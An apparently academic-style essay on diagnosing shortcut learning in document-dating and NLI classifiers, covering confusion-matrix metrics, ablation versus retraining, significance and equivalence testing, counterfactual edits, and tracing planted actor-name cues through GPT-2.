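| True decade | Labelled 1960s | Labelled 1970s | Labelled 1980s | Labelled 1990s | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 14 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 1970s | 3 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 20 |
| 1980s | 1 | 4 | 11 | 4 | 20 |
| 1990s | 0 | 1 | 4 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 18 | 21 | 21 | 20 | 80 |

The classifier got 52 of the 80 articles right, missed 23 by one decade and missed 5 by two. Its accuracy is 65%, its accuracy within one class is 75 / 80 = 94%, and its mean absolute error is (23 × 1 + 5 × 2) / 80 = 0.41 decades.

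The formula for quadratic weighted kappa is

κ = 1 − Σ (*i* − *j*)² *O*ᵢⱼ / Σ (*i* − *j*)² *E*ᵢⱼ

*O*ᵢⱼ is the number of articles in row *i* and column *j*. *E*ᵢⱼ is the number expected there if the predictions were unrelated to the true decades. *A Dictionary-based approach to Time Series Ordinal Classification* (2023) defines it as the row total times the column total, divided by the number of articles. For the top left cell, this gives 20 × 18 / 80 = 4.5. The upper sum is 23 × 1 + 5 × 4 = 43 and the lower one is 196, so κ = 1 − 43 / 196 = 0.78. κ is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that does no better than chance.

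The next table compares this classifier with two others. One gets the same articles right but spreads its errors evenly, and the other labels every article "1970s".

| Measure | Matrix above | Errors spread evenly | Always "1970s" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65% | 65% | 25% |
| Accuracy within one class | 94% | 84% | 75% |
| Mean absolute error | 0.41 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.00 |

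High accuracy within one class is easy to reach when there are few classes, since a program that never looks at the articles scores 75%. Mean absolute error needs a baseline for the same reason. Pokrywka and Graliński (2022), in *Temporal Language Modeling for Short Text Document Classification with Transformers*, predicted the year of Irish Times headlines from 1996 to 2019. Their RoBERTa model was off by 3.4 years on average, which is less impressive than it sounds because always answering with the mean year gives an error of only 5.8 years.

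Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it also depends on how common each class is, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out. One can safely compare kappas from before and after an ablation if the test articles are the same, but kappas from two different collections are much harder to compare.

### When one column fills up

If nearly all the predictions are in one column of the matrix, the classifier is giving a default answer instead of distinguishing between the classes. The "always 1970s" classifier is an extreme case. This pattern is worth looking for in any matrix, since accuracy can hide it when one class is large. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2021), a study of automatic essay marking, notes that giving every essay the most common mark can be right 60% of the time or more, while kappa is zero.

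A full column often means that the test texts differ from the training texts in some way that the classifier relies on. If the classifier learned that long articles are recent, and every article in a new collection is long, it will label them all recent. Fake-news classifiers can likewise put every article in one class when researchers test them on another source.

Milder cases are common and can be detected without the matrix. For any class, recall divided by precision equals the number of documents the classifier assigned to it divided by the number that belong to it. *Automatic Classification of Arabic Literature into Historical Eras* (Alhathloul and Ahmad, 2026) reports a recall of 75.8% and a precision of 56.3% for poems from the Islamic era, so the classifier chose that era about a third more often than it occurred. For the pre-Islamic era, recall was 50.7% and precision was 68.2%,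 so the classifier chose it about a quarter less often than it occurred. Some of the Islamic era's high recall comes from the classifier choosing that era too often.

### Other sources of neighbouring errors

A classifier that uses only length can also make mostly neighbouring errors. Suppose article lengths were log-normally distributed, the typical length doubled every decade, and lengths within a decade varied as much as they did in the New York Times of the 1970s. For articles from a decade other than the first or last, about 85% of the classifier's errors would then place the article in a neighbouring decade.

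Years can have the same effect. About nine in ten of the years mentioned in newspaper articles are no later than the year of publication, and many are recent. A program that picks the decade of the latest year in the text will put a 1992 article in the 1980s if the latest year it mentions is 1989. A program that correctly treats the latest year as a lower limit can err in the other direction, because an article that mentions 2003 might come from the 2000s or the 2010s. Together, these two errors would put 2000s articles in the 1990s and the 2010s, as BERT did.

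Decade boundaries add errors whatever the classifier uses. Suppose a program estimates the year of every article with an error of −2, −1, 0, +1 or +2 years, all equally likely. It would still put 12% of the articles from any decade except the first and last in the wrong decade. These articles would all come from the first two or last two years of their decade, and the program would put them all in a neighbouring one.

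The training method can also make near misses more common. Lee and colleagues trained their networks to predict the decade, half-decade, quarter-decade and year together, with a penalty when the answers disagreed. This encourages predictions close to the right year even when they are wrong. The date predictor in *Chronologic* is also penalised less for a near miss, because its training targets are spread over neighbouring date bins. Gunasekaran and colleagues used ordinary cross-entropy, which treats all wrong decades alike, so their pattern must come from the articles.

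Two studies show limited or suspect cues leading to neighbouring errors. *Decoding the Past* (Pinto, Pinho and Pratas, 2025) sorted English books into five centuries. Its full model was 76.7% accurate, with a mean absolute error of 0.268 centuries. Dividing that error by the share of wrong answers (0.268 / 0.233) gives an average miss of 1.15 centuries. If the errors were spread evenly over the five classes, the average miss would be 2 centuries.

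Pinto and colleagues also trained a model only on surface measurements, including word and sentence length, punctuation, capitals and the proportion of digits, without giving it the words themselves. Its accuracy was lower, at 65.8%. If the paper's accuracy and error figures come from the same run, its wrong answers were also off by an average of 1.15 centuries, so about 85% or more of each model's errors must have been in a neighbouring century. The most important measurement for telling centuries apart was the proportion of digits, which written years help to raise. Pinto and colleagues reasonably take the full model's near misses as evidence of "temporal ordering rather than random confusion", but the surface model's errors show the same ordering.

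The second example is the Arabic study, where the likely shortcut is the author. Alhathloul and Ahmad tested their classifier on prose and other texts from five eras, first with authors absent from the training data and then with authors who appeared in it. Accuracy rose from 43.6% to 65.8%, presumably because the classifier could recognise individual writers. In the first test, it mainly confused consecutive eras, which the researchers attribute to the lack of sharp boundaries between eras. Such errors persisted in the second test, where the classifier assigned about half of the texts from the middle era to one adjacent era.

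Errors between neighbouring classes can remain even when all documents are the same length. In *Modeling Language Change in Historical Corpora*, Zampieri, Malmasi and Dras (2016) built artificial Portuguese documents of about 330 tokens each by mixing sentences from different books of the same century. A classifier that counted words assigned 99.8% of them to the correct century. Its few errors were between the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and length can't explain them. But the training and test documents drew their sentences from the same 100 books, so the classifier could have identified the century from the names of characters, for example.

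We would expect a classifier that uses content to confuse neighbouring classes, but we would expect the same of one that uses length, years or authors. This pattern mainly rules out a classifier whose errors are unrelated to time.

### Two misdated articles

Gunasekaran and colleagues print excerpts from two articles that BERT wrongly put in the 1980s. The first, from the 1990s, discusses limits on American and Soviet troops. They attribute the error to the words "Moscow" and "Soviet", and to events not dividing neatly into decades. The excerpt supports the second explanation especially well. It treats the Soviet Union as a current party to negotiations, and the Soviet Union ceased to exist in December 1991, so the article almost certainly dates from 1990 or 1991. BERT may have been off by only a year or two, and a human reader who wasn't told the date could easily have made the same mistake.

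The second is the baseball reminiscence about the 1988 season. It was written in the 2010s, so BERT was wrong by three decades. The manager's name, the Dodgers and the year all belong to the decade the writer describes.

Researchers call the period that a document discusses its focus time. *It's High Time* (2025), a survey of how programs answer questions about time, gives the example of a 2021 article about the attacks of 11 September 2001. The article's focus time is September 2001. BERT seems to have predicted the focus time of the baseball piece instead of its publication date. Kumar and colleagues saw something similar with short Wikipedia texts about the events of particular years. Their model dated texts with words such as "Roman", "Empire" and "Han" to the second century BC, because the training biographies from that period were all about Greek, Roman and Chinese figures and used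 the same vocabulary.

In the confusion matrix, the Soviet article is one cell from the diagonal and the baseball article is three, although topic words probably misled BERT both times. An error's distance from the diagonal is therefore weak evidence of whether content or a shortcut caused it.

Naive Bayes, which only counts words, misclassified articles similar to those BERT misclassified. This suggests that vocabulary caused the errors, though articles near a decade boundary would be hard for any classifier.

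### Telling the explanations apart

A more informative test is to compare the classifier's matrix with the matrix of a cue-only baseline. For the New York Times articles, the log-normal length curves allow an estimate. The most accurate length-only rule labels articles under about 77 words "1960s", those up to 144 words "1980s", those up to 345 words "1990s" and nearly all longer ones "2010s". It never chooses the 1970s and almost never the 2000s, because other decades are more likely at almost every length. In percent of each true decade, it would give:

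| True decade | Labelled 1960s | Labelled 1980s | Labelled 1990s | Labelled 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 81 | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| 1970s | 10 | 31 | 48 | 11 |
| 1980s | 10 | 31 | 48 | 11 |
| 1990s | 5 | 26 | 55 | 13 |
| 2000s | 15 | 21 | 37 | 27 |
| 2010s | 13 | 20 | 38 | 29 |

Only about 45% of these errors fall in a neighbouring decade, compared with 36% if each decade's errors were spread evenly. Typical length in this collection changed little after the 1960s, so a classifier using length alone would not concentrate its errors strongly in neighbouring decades. Its most recognisable error would be labelling short recent articles "1960s", a distant decade.

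An estimated 11% of the 1970s articles have fewer than 80 words, but BERT misdated only 5.2% of all articles from that decade. It must therefore have dated at least half of the short ones correctly, so it wasn't assigning articles to the 1960s just because they were short. It may still have used length together with other evidence.

Breaking the errors down by length would directly test whether BERT relies on it. If it does, short articles from the 2010s should be misdated to the 1960s more often than long ones, and the 1960s articles it misdates should be unusually long. *Chronologic* avoids part of the problem by comparing each text's predicted date only with predictions for genuine passages of the same date and similar length.

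To check the effect of explicit years, one can divide the test articles into those that mention a year from their own decade, those that mention only earlier years and those that mention none. If the wrong predictions in the second group match the decade of the latest year mentioned, as with the baseball piece, the classifier may be treating that year as the publication date, though other words about the same period could have the same effect. The articles without years show the pattern of errors without that cue. Gunasekaran and colleagues recorded the year and month of every article, so they could also have checked whether the confusions between neighbouring decades came mainly from articles published in years such as 1989 and 1990.

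Such breakdowns can reveal groups that an average hides. When Lee and colleagues ran their American-trained networks on Korean chart songs from the 2000s, the median prediction was 2.7 years too early. The networks dated many dance and hip-hop songs about right, but placed many ballads and R&B songs several years too early.

The last comparison is the cell-by-cell difference between the confusion matrices before and after an ablation. With years removed, BERT assigned about four more in every hundred 2010s articles to a wrong decade. If it had been using years to tell the 2010s from the 2000s, most of these extra errors should appear in the 2000s column. If they are scattered or fall in the 1960s column, something else probably changed. Gunasekaran and colleagues describe the patterns before and after as almost the same, but matrices that look similar overall can still differ by this much.

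Interpreting small differences in single cells requires repeated training runs. The six network designs that Lee and colleagues tried had similar average accuracy across decades, from 67.0% to 71.2%, but their accuracy on songs from the 2010s ranged from 28.9% to 50.9%.

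## What a small drop in accuracy shows

When Gunasekaran and colleagues removed the years from their articles, accuracy fell from 82% to about 79%, and they concluded that the years hardly mattered. But the 79% came from a new model, which was trained without the years and learned to use whatever other evidence the articles contained. The small drop therefore does not show that the original model made little use of the years.

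In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) imagine a person learning a task from examples that contain giveaways. If the teacher cuts the relevant part out of each example, the person can only learn the giveaways, but someone who gets the complete examples may still learn the task properly. What people learn from incomplete examples therefore doesn't show what they would have learned from complete ones. Removing years reverses this experiment by cutting out the giveaways instead. A model trained without years has to learn from names and events, which a model trained with years may never need to do.

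### Two questions and four scores

In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) distinguish model reliance from algorithm reliance, which people confuse here. Model reliance is how much the accuracy of one fixed model depends on a variable. Algorithm reliance is how much accuracy drops when the variable is removed and the training procedure is run again. They point out that algorithm reliance compares two models, so it does not measure how much either model relies on the variable.

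In these terms, a test-time ablation estimates model reliance and a retraining ablation estimates algorithm reliance. With two kinds of training text and two kinds of test text, there are four possible scores:

| Training texts | Tested with years | Tested without years |
|---|---|---|
| With years | Ordinary accuracy (82%) | How well this model copes when the years are gone (not measured) |
| Without years | How much years disturb a model that never trained on them (not measured) | How well a new model can do the task without years (about 79%) |

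The New York Times study measured the two scores on the diagonal. The top right score, which would have tested its claim, could be 80% or 55% without contradicting anything in the paper. At 55%, the original classifier would depend heavily on years and be a poor choice for undated clippings that mention no years, even though its developers could train a good replacement. The bottom left score is mainly useful as a check. If years lower the accuracy of a model trained without them, the drop gives some idea of how much a mismatch between training and test texts reduces accuracy by itself.

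A large drop in a retraining ablation can still be evidence about the original model. If no model could get above 60% without years, a model that scored 82% must have been using them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, make this argument for a method that removes the parts of the input thought to be important, then retrains. If accuracy drops, the original model very likely used those parts. If it doesn't, either the model didn't use them or the same information was available elsewhere in the input.

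The 3-point drop in accuracy is weak evidence that the original classifier used the years. They are the obvious reason it did better than a model without them, but the difference could also have come from chance in training or from the damage that deleting the years did to the sentences.

Even if accuracy had not fallen at all, that would not have settled whether the classifier uses content, because models with the same accuracy can use very different evidence. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT 100 times on the sentence pairs of MNLI, changing only the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test pairs. The researchers then tested the models on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", which share the same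 words although the first sentence does not imply the second. A model that treats shared words as a sign of implication gets every such pair wrong. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%.

### When altered texts look unfamiliar

A test-time ablation avoids retraining, but removing the cue may make a text unlike anything in the training data, and the model may do badly for that reason alone.

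Hooker and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. They took ResNet-50, a standard image classifier that got 76.68% of test pictures right, and replaced a random 90% of each picture's pixels with an average colour. The model's accuracy fell to 0.5%. New models trained on pictures altered in the same way averaged 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was still there, so the original model's accuracy fell largely because the altered pictures looked unlike the ones it was trained on.

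Text classifiers have the same problem on a smaller scale. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, removed the same randomly chosen words from test sentences in several ways. On a sentiment dataset, BERT's accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower when each removed word was replaced with a vector of zeros than when it was replaced with the mask token, which is used in BERT's pretraining. Since the missing words were the same, the gap must come from the way they were removed.

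Hase and colleagues don't fully accept the usual objection, though. They argue that, for a single trained model, replacing the words is clearly what lowered its confidence. They are concerned instead that a model's response to unfamiliar input depends partly on its random starting weights rather than on anything it learned from the data. They suggest adding a copy of each training text with most of its words removed at random, so that the model becomes familiar with gaps. This made the models much more robust to missing words but lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. It also produces a different model, so it doesn't help someone who has to examine an existing classifier.

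The practical test for an existing classifier is to make an equally large change that should not matter and compare the two drops in accuracy. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) do this in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* by masking the same number of random tokens. Suppose the original New York Times classifier scored 82% on intact articles, 74% with the years masked and 80% with equally many other words masked in the same articles. About 2 of the 8 points lost would then be due to masking in general, and the other 6 to masking the years. This split is rough because random words carry some content, so the 2 points probably overstate the effect of masking itself. Masking numbers that aren't years, such as prices or crowd sizes, would be a closer match.

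Fisher and colleagues keep the cue familiar in a different way, by exchanging its values between examples. The years in one article would go into another, so that every article still contained plausible years but they no longer said anything about its date. Model reliance is then a ratio:

model reliance = expected loss with the cue exchanged / expected loss with the cue intact

If the loss is the share of wrong answers, and errors rise from 18% to 27%, model reliance is 27/18, or 1.5. A value of 1 means the exchange did not change the loss. The exchange reduces the problem of unfamiliar text but does not remove it, because it can create impossible articles, such as a report from 1965 that mentions 2014.

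### Cues that can replace each other

Ablating one cue at a time works poorly, with either kind of ablation, if another cue carries the same information. In the housing office example, suppose there are equal numbers of complaints and enquiries, and the web form now prints both "Form 7" at the top and "F7" at the bottom of some letters. The presence or absence of these marks matches the label for 90% of letters. A classifier that uses only the content of the letters is 70% accurate.

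Content adds nothing while either mark is available. If the mistakes of the two kinds of evidence are unrelated, the mark is right in 79% of the cases where they disagree, so the best rule always follows the mark. The table gives accuracy in percent for a new model trained without the removed marks, and for two original models that learned nothing about content:

| Marks removed | New model, retrained | Original that reads only the top mark | Original that accepts either mark |
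|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Top | 90 | 50 | 90 |
| Bottom | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Both | 70 | 50 | 50 |

Retraining without the top mark doesn't lower accuracy, and neither does retraining without the bottom mark, but removing both lowers it by 20 points. A researcher who ran only the two single-mark tests might wrongly report that the classifier uses neither mark. The test-time ablation detects the model that uses only the top mark, but misses the one that can use either. Removing both marks is the only test that detects every model in the table.

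Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limit and show on artificial data that accuracy may not fall until a whole set of redundant features has been removed. Madsen and colleagues give the example of "The movie is great. I really liked it.", where the second sentence still shows the opinion after "great" is removed. To deal with this, they mask the tokens that seem most important, retrain the model, work out which tokens are important to the new model, mask those too, and repeat. On a set of long medical records with many repetitions, one method of ranking tokens passed their test only when they recalculated the tokens' importance after each round.

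The same routine would suit a document-dating study. After removing four-digit years and retraining the model, the researcher checks which words it depends on most. If "the '90s" or a web link with a year in it is high on the list, the researcher removes it too, retrains the model, and checks again.

An ablation test should also remove both length and years at once, which Gunasekaran and colleagues never tried. Their articles without years kept their original lengths, and their truncated articles kept any years before the cut, so each test left the other suspected cue in place. The retrained model may have relied more on that remaining cue. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) cites a finding that reducing a model's dependence on one shortcut increases its dependence on others.

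The two cues carry partly different information, so the joint effect could be modest. Length mostly separates the 1960s from everything later, while years seem to help more with recent decades. If the two effects added up, removing both cues would lower accuracy by about 3 + 2 = 5 points, to 77%. A score well below that would mean that when only one cue was removed, the classifier had made up for it by relying on the other. The test would also need a stronger length control than truncation.

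The cue-only baseline has a related weakness. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, show that two cues can each be useless alone and decisive together. They worked with SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs whose three labels say whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They proposed adding one of three code words to the first sentence and one of three others to the second:

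| Code word in first sentence | With B in second sentence | With D in second sentence | With F in second sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Follows | Neither | Contradicts |
| C | Contradicts | Follows | Neither |
| E | Neither | Contradicts | Follows |

Every code word appears once with each label, so a baseline given only one code word can do no better than chance. With both code words, a model can get every label right without using the meaning of either sentence.

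Feng and colleagues found a milder case in the real data. A BERT classifier that saw only the second sentence was right for 70.1% of pairs. Adding the last noun of the first sentence, such as "camera", raised that to 74.6%, although a human reader would learn almost nothing from the noun. With the noun, the classifier was right for 15% of the pairs it had got wrong using the second sentence alone.

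Years and length could combine in a similar way. An article that mentions 1965 could be from any of the six decades, and a length of 35 words suggests the 1960s but is far from conclusive. An article with both is much more likely to be from the 1960s. A baseline for this collection should therefore be given the word count and the latest year together as well as separately. A high score would still show only that a classifier could use these features, not that it does. Srikanth and Rudinger stress this point about SNLI. Their baseline got 70% from one sentence of each pair, but a model trained on both sentences often changed its answer correctly when they rewrote the other sentence.

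### Whether the fall is larger than chance

So far the argument has taken the drops of 2 and 3 points as real. Part of any difference comes from the choice of test articles, and the standard error gives its typical size. For an accuracy *p* on *n* articles, it is

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The paper gives 29,317 test articles for Naive Bayes. If BERT had as many, the standard error at 82% accuracy would be √(0.82 × 0.18 / 29,317) = 0.0022, or 0.22 points. The standard error of the difference between 82% and 79% on two separate samples of that size would be 0.33 points, so a 3-point fall is about nine standard errors and can't be sampling noise. Even with 3,000 test articles, the fall would be about three standard errors. Rounding adds more uncertainty than sampling, because the paper gives accuracy in whole percentages. A reported fall from 82% to 80% could be anything from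 1 to 3 points.

If both models label the same articles, a paired test is more sensitive. McNemar's test ignores the articles that both models get right or both get wrong. It uses *b*, the number that only the original model gets right, and *c*, the number that only the new model gets right:

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

If neither model is better, McNemar's statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. Suppose there are 1,000 test articles. Both models get 740 right and 130 wrong, the original alone gets 80 right, and the new one alone gets 50 right. The accuracies are then 82% and 79%. If we treat the two sets of results as separate samples, the accuracies differ by only 1.7 standard errors, which is inconclusive. McNemar's test gives (80 − 50)² / (80 + 50) = 6.9, which is fairly strong evidence of a difference.

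Both counts are worth publishing in any case. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of models that judge where an AI agent went wrong, notes that a difference in accuracy equals gains minus losses, and reports the losses as well. On 1,000 articles, a 3-point fall made up of 30 losses and no gains suggests that the removal affected a particular group of articles. With 150 losses and 120 gains, the fall is still 3 points, but the models differ on 270 articles, and most of those differences cancel out.

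### Variation between training runs

McNemar's test compares two particular models. It doesn't show whether they differ because of the missing years or because of chance in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. McCoy and colleagues trained 100 BERT models on the same data, and the best and worst were 1.2 points apart on 9,815 sentence pairs, a difference of about 118 pairs. On average, two of their models gave different labels to 6.9% of the pairs. If the best and worst also disagreed on 6.9%, or about 677 pairs, McNemar's test would give a statistic of at least 118² / 677 = 20.6, which is highly significant. Two typical models would differ less, since these are the extremes of 100.

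Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained small image classifiers tens of thousands of times. After 64 passes through the data, the models' accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.15 points, and models that happened to score high on one half of the test set did no better than average on the other half. After 4 passes, the standard deviation was 0.56 points, and the models differed in quality. Jordan also found little real variation between fully fine-tuned versions of the smaller BERT model, but more for the larger one.

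Gunasekaran and colleagues trained five new layers on a frozen encoder for two passes through the data, a setup that none of these results covers. They report one result per condition, so the variation between their runs is unknown. If runs had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 0.3 × √2, or about 0.4 points, and a 3-point fall would clearly exceed chance variation. If runs had a standard deviation of 1 point, the figure for the difference would be about 1.4 points, and a 2-point fall could easily be luck.

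Repeating each condition with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements of training) would settle this. Hooker and colleagues and Madsen and colleagues both used five runs per condition. Hase and colleagues resampled both the test texts and the seeds 100,000 times, so their intervals cover chance variation from both. Repeating runs with a frozen encoder takes little compute, because its vectors for each article don't change between runs of the same condition. The team could have computed the vectors once per condition and retrained only the added layers.

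### Deciding beforehand what counts as no effect

There may be a real difference even when a test finds no significant one. With 500 test articles in each condition, a fall from 82% to 79% has a 95% interval from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 8, which is compatible with both no effect and a large one.

Researchers need an equivalence test to support a claim of no meaningful effect. They choose a margin, the largest change they would still consider unimportant, before they see the results. They then calculate a 90% interval for the change, which corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, and claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies within the margin. Ravuru and Srivastava instead set a threshold for claiming an effect. They say a model exploits a cue only if removing it lowers the predicted probability by more than a minimum amount and the change is statistically significant,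 so a trivial effect in a huge sample doesn't count.

For the New York Times years, the 90% interval for the drop in accuracy is about 2.5 to 3.5 points, counting only sampling error. The result would pass with a margin of 5 points and fail with a margin of 2, so researchers have to choose the margin before they see the result. A sensible margin also depends on how many articles contain the cue, because removing a cue found in few articles can't change overall accuracy much, even if the classifier relies on it completely in those articles.

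If the six decades were equally common, a new model trained without four-digit years kept about 95% of the original's advantage over guessing [(79 − 17) / (82 − 17)]. The model trained on truncated articles kept about 97%, though truncation left most of the length cue intact. These figures can't establish that years or length had "no effect", because Gunasekaran and colleagues set no margin for how small a drop would be negligible.

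## Editing the cue in a text and watching the prediction

Accuracy changes only when a prediction goes from right to wrong or back, so it can miss a cue that moves many predictions part of the way. A counterfactual edit can detect these smaller movements. The researcher keeps the trained model, changes the cue in one text without changing the correct label, and records how far the predicted probability moves:

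Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

The label in the formula is the one the cue usually accompanies. Suppose the housing office's classifier gives an enquiry with "Form 7" at the top a 0.90 probability of being a complaint, and 0.30 after someone deletes "Form 7". Δp is then −0.60, or −60 percentage points. A test-time ablation makes such changes across a whole test set, usually by a mechanical rule. Editing one text at a time lets the researcher keep the sentences grammatical and check that their meaning hasn't changed.

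### Testing whether a model uses a cue

Ravuru and Srivastava automated this test in UNMASK, a pipeline from August 2026. It first looks for cues that go with a label in the data, then edits texts to find out which of those cues a particular model uses. For the sentence pairs of MNLI, it has four main steps:

1. GPT-4o receives 5,000 training pairs in small batches, without their labels, and suggests surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that is true or false for any pair, such as a check that the second sentence has over 1.5 times as many words as the first. Another model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code. Of 625 suggestions, 172 remain after the pipeline drops duplicates and faulty rules.
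2. The pipeline tests whether each pattern goes with a label in 70% of the pairs, corrects for the number of tests, and repeats the test on the other 30%. The odds of the label must be at least 1.5 times as high when the pattern is present. The ten best patterns go forward.
3. GPT-4o rewrites pairs to remove the pattern with as few changes as possible. The code from the first step checks that the pattern is gone. Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without knowing the original label, and the two labels must match. After a failure, GPT-4o tries again with feedback.
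4. The pipeline calculates Δp for every accepted edit. It counts the cue as used if the probability falls by more than 3 points on average and a paired t-test is significant at the 1% level.

(The paper's printed formula for Δp has the edited text in both terms, which would always give zero.)

The edits confirmed nine of the ten cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Here are six of the ten, with the average change in probability in points:

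| Cue | Label it goes with | Odds ratio | Average Δp | Edited pairs | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences share more than two words | Follows | 3.49 | −15.0 | 106 | Yes | Yes |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 3.26 | −11.1 | 93 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 | 421 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradicts | 5.39 | −6.8 | 78 | Yes | No |
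| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "nothing" | Contradicts | 8.05 | −10.1 | 47 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 | 27 | No | No |

These changes are presumably for BERT, since the changes for RoBERTa were under 3 points on the cues that only BERT uses. Negation affected both models, even though it had the weakest link to its label of any cue. The cue with the strongest link did not pass the test on either model. Both models use a length cue.

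Before making any edits, the pipeline checked whether each model chose the cue's label too often on pairs that contained the cue but had a different label. Both models did so for all ten cues, so observation alone would not have separated them. One likely reason is that cues occur together. A pair with "every" in one sentence and "no" in the other also contains a negation, so the negation alone could cause the error.

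The failure of the last cue in the table is less informative than it looks. The paired t-test divides the average change by its standard error:

*t* = mean(Δp) / (*s* / √*n*)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the changes and *n* is the number of edited pairs. Dividing *t* by √*n* gives the size of the effect in standard deviations. For BERT, that is 1.64 / √27 = 0.32 for the cue that failed and 5.75 / √421 = 0.28 for negation, which passed. The first cue failed because it had only 27 pairs, and by the paper's calculation the test had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect that large. Ravuru and Srivastava still lean towards concluding that neither model uses that cue. Their results agree across three training runs, but every run used the same edited pairs, so the agreement is weak evidence that other pairs would give the same result.

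On film reviews, the pipeline confirmed none of the cues tested, five in one collection and eight in another. Words such as "superb" and "stupid" correlated with the labels, with average odds ratios of about 5, but removing them changed BERT's predictions by less than a point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words express the sentiment that the classifier is meant to detect. BERT may still use these words. Each edit had to keep the review's sentiment, so other criticism had to replace "stupid", and BERT may have used that instead.

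### Edits that change more than the cue

In one of UNMASK's examples, the second sentence denies that Nepalese temples can take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o changed this clause to "because this construction style is unknown", replaced "neither" with "cannot", and deleted "all" twice from the first sentence. These edits removed four of the ten cues at once, so the change in probability can't show which of them mattered.

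By default, the pipeline removes all the cues it finds in a text at once. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that Δp is therefore an upper bound on what each cue contributes. They ran a stricter test on online comments labeled for toxicity, in which each edit had to remove one cue and keep the others. For BERT, nine of the ten cues still passed. Interjections failed, although removing them together with other cues had lowered the probability of toxicity by 24 points.

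An edit can also change the correct label. A human reviewer checked 100 edits that the pipeline had accepted; 94 kept the label and 98 removed the cue. Five of the 50 sentence pairs failed on a strict reading, for example because "never" had become "rarely". If a pair no longer contains a clear contradiction, the model should assign a lower probability to contradiction. If this happens in one edit out of ten and lowers the probability by 30 points each time, the average falls by 3 points, which is UNMASK's threshold, even if the model doesn't use the cue.

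Control edits help with some of these problems, much as masking random words does in a test-time ablation. For negations, the researcher would reword other parts of the same sentences and subtract the average Δp of those control edits from the average Δp of the real edits. UNMASK has no such control for its sentence pairs. GPT-4o's rewriting barely changed the predictions for its film reviews, which offers some reassurance, but those texts and labels were different.

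### Names that agree or conflict with the label

Researchers can also insert a cue and choose which label it points to. Grunenwald and colleagues did this with actors' names in film reviews. In 5% of their training reviews, they replaced an actor's name with Morgan Freeman's or Adam Sandler's. Freeman's name went with positive reviews and Sandler's with negative ones, always in one half of the data and 85% of the time in the other. They then trained a linear layer on a frozen DistilBERT and tested it on three versions of each review:

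| Version of the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.759 |
| Name agrees with the label | 0.870 |
| Name conflicts with the label | 0.574 |

Changing which of two names appears in a review moved accuracy by about 30 points. Ordinary testing would barely have revealed this, because few reviews contained either name. The classifier was 75.5% accurate on data like its training data, close to its accuracy on the original reviews.

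The conflicting name lowered accuracy by 22 points on negative reviews and 15 on positive ones. Averaging the two changes can be misleading because a gain on one class can offset a loss on the other. With the strongest setting of invariant risk minimization, the training method that penalises cues of varying reliability, accuracy fell by only 5 points on average. But the classifier still responded to the names, and its accuracy fell by 15 points on negative reviews and rose by 5 on positive reviews that mentioned Sandler.

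The original reviews are an imperfect control because DistilBERT may have learned associations with both actors during pretraining, and these could account for some of the effect. Testing the same names on a model trained on reviews without the planted link would show how much.

### Tracing a name through the network

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) created the actor-name test and used it to find which parts of a network process the cue. They trained GPT-2, an early text-generating model, to classify reviews. When about 0.3% of the training reviews contained a planted name, a conflicting name lowered accuracy by 33 points on average. At 1%, the model misclassified every review with a conflicting name.

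The controls were random names with the same gender and number of tokens as the planted ones. GPT-2 labelled 83.1% of positive reviews correctly with a random name and 63.5% with the planted name associated with negative reviews. The 19.6-point difference therefore isn't a general effect of inserting a different name.

They then looked for the cause among GPT-2's attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information from one token to another. Their method, path patching, takes three runs:

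1. Run the model on a review with the planted name.
2. Run it on the same review with a random name and store the output of every component.
3. Run it on the first version again, but replace one component's output with the stored one, and measure how the gap between the scores for the two labels changes.

If the gap changes a lot, that component carries information about the name to the prediction. The largest change came from head 2 in layer 11, the last layer (counting from zero). Two heads in the previous layer had smaller effects. These heads attended more to planted names than to random ones and pushed the prediction towards a label. They depended on information that earlier parts of the network, especially the first layer, had attached to the name.

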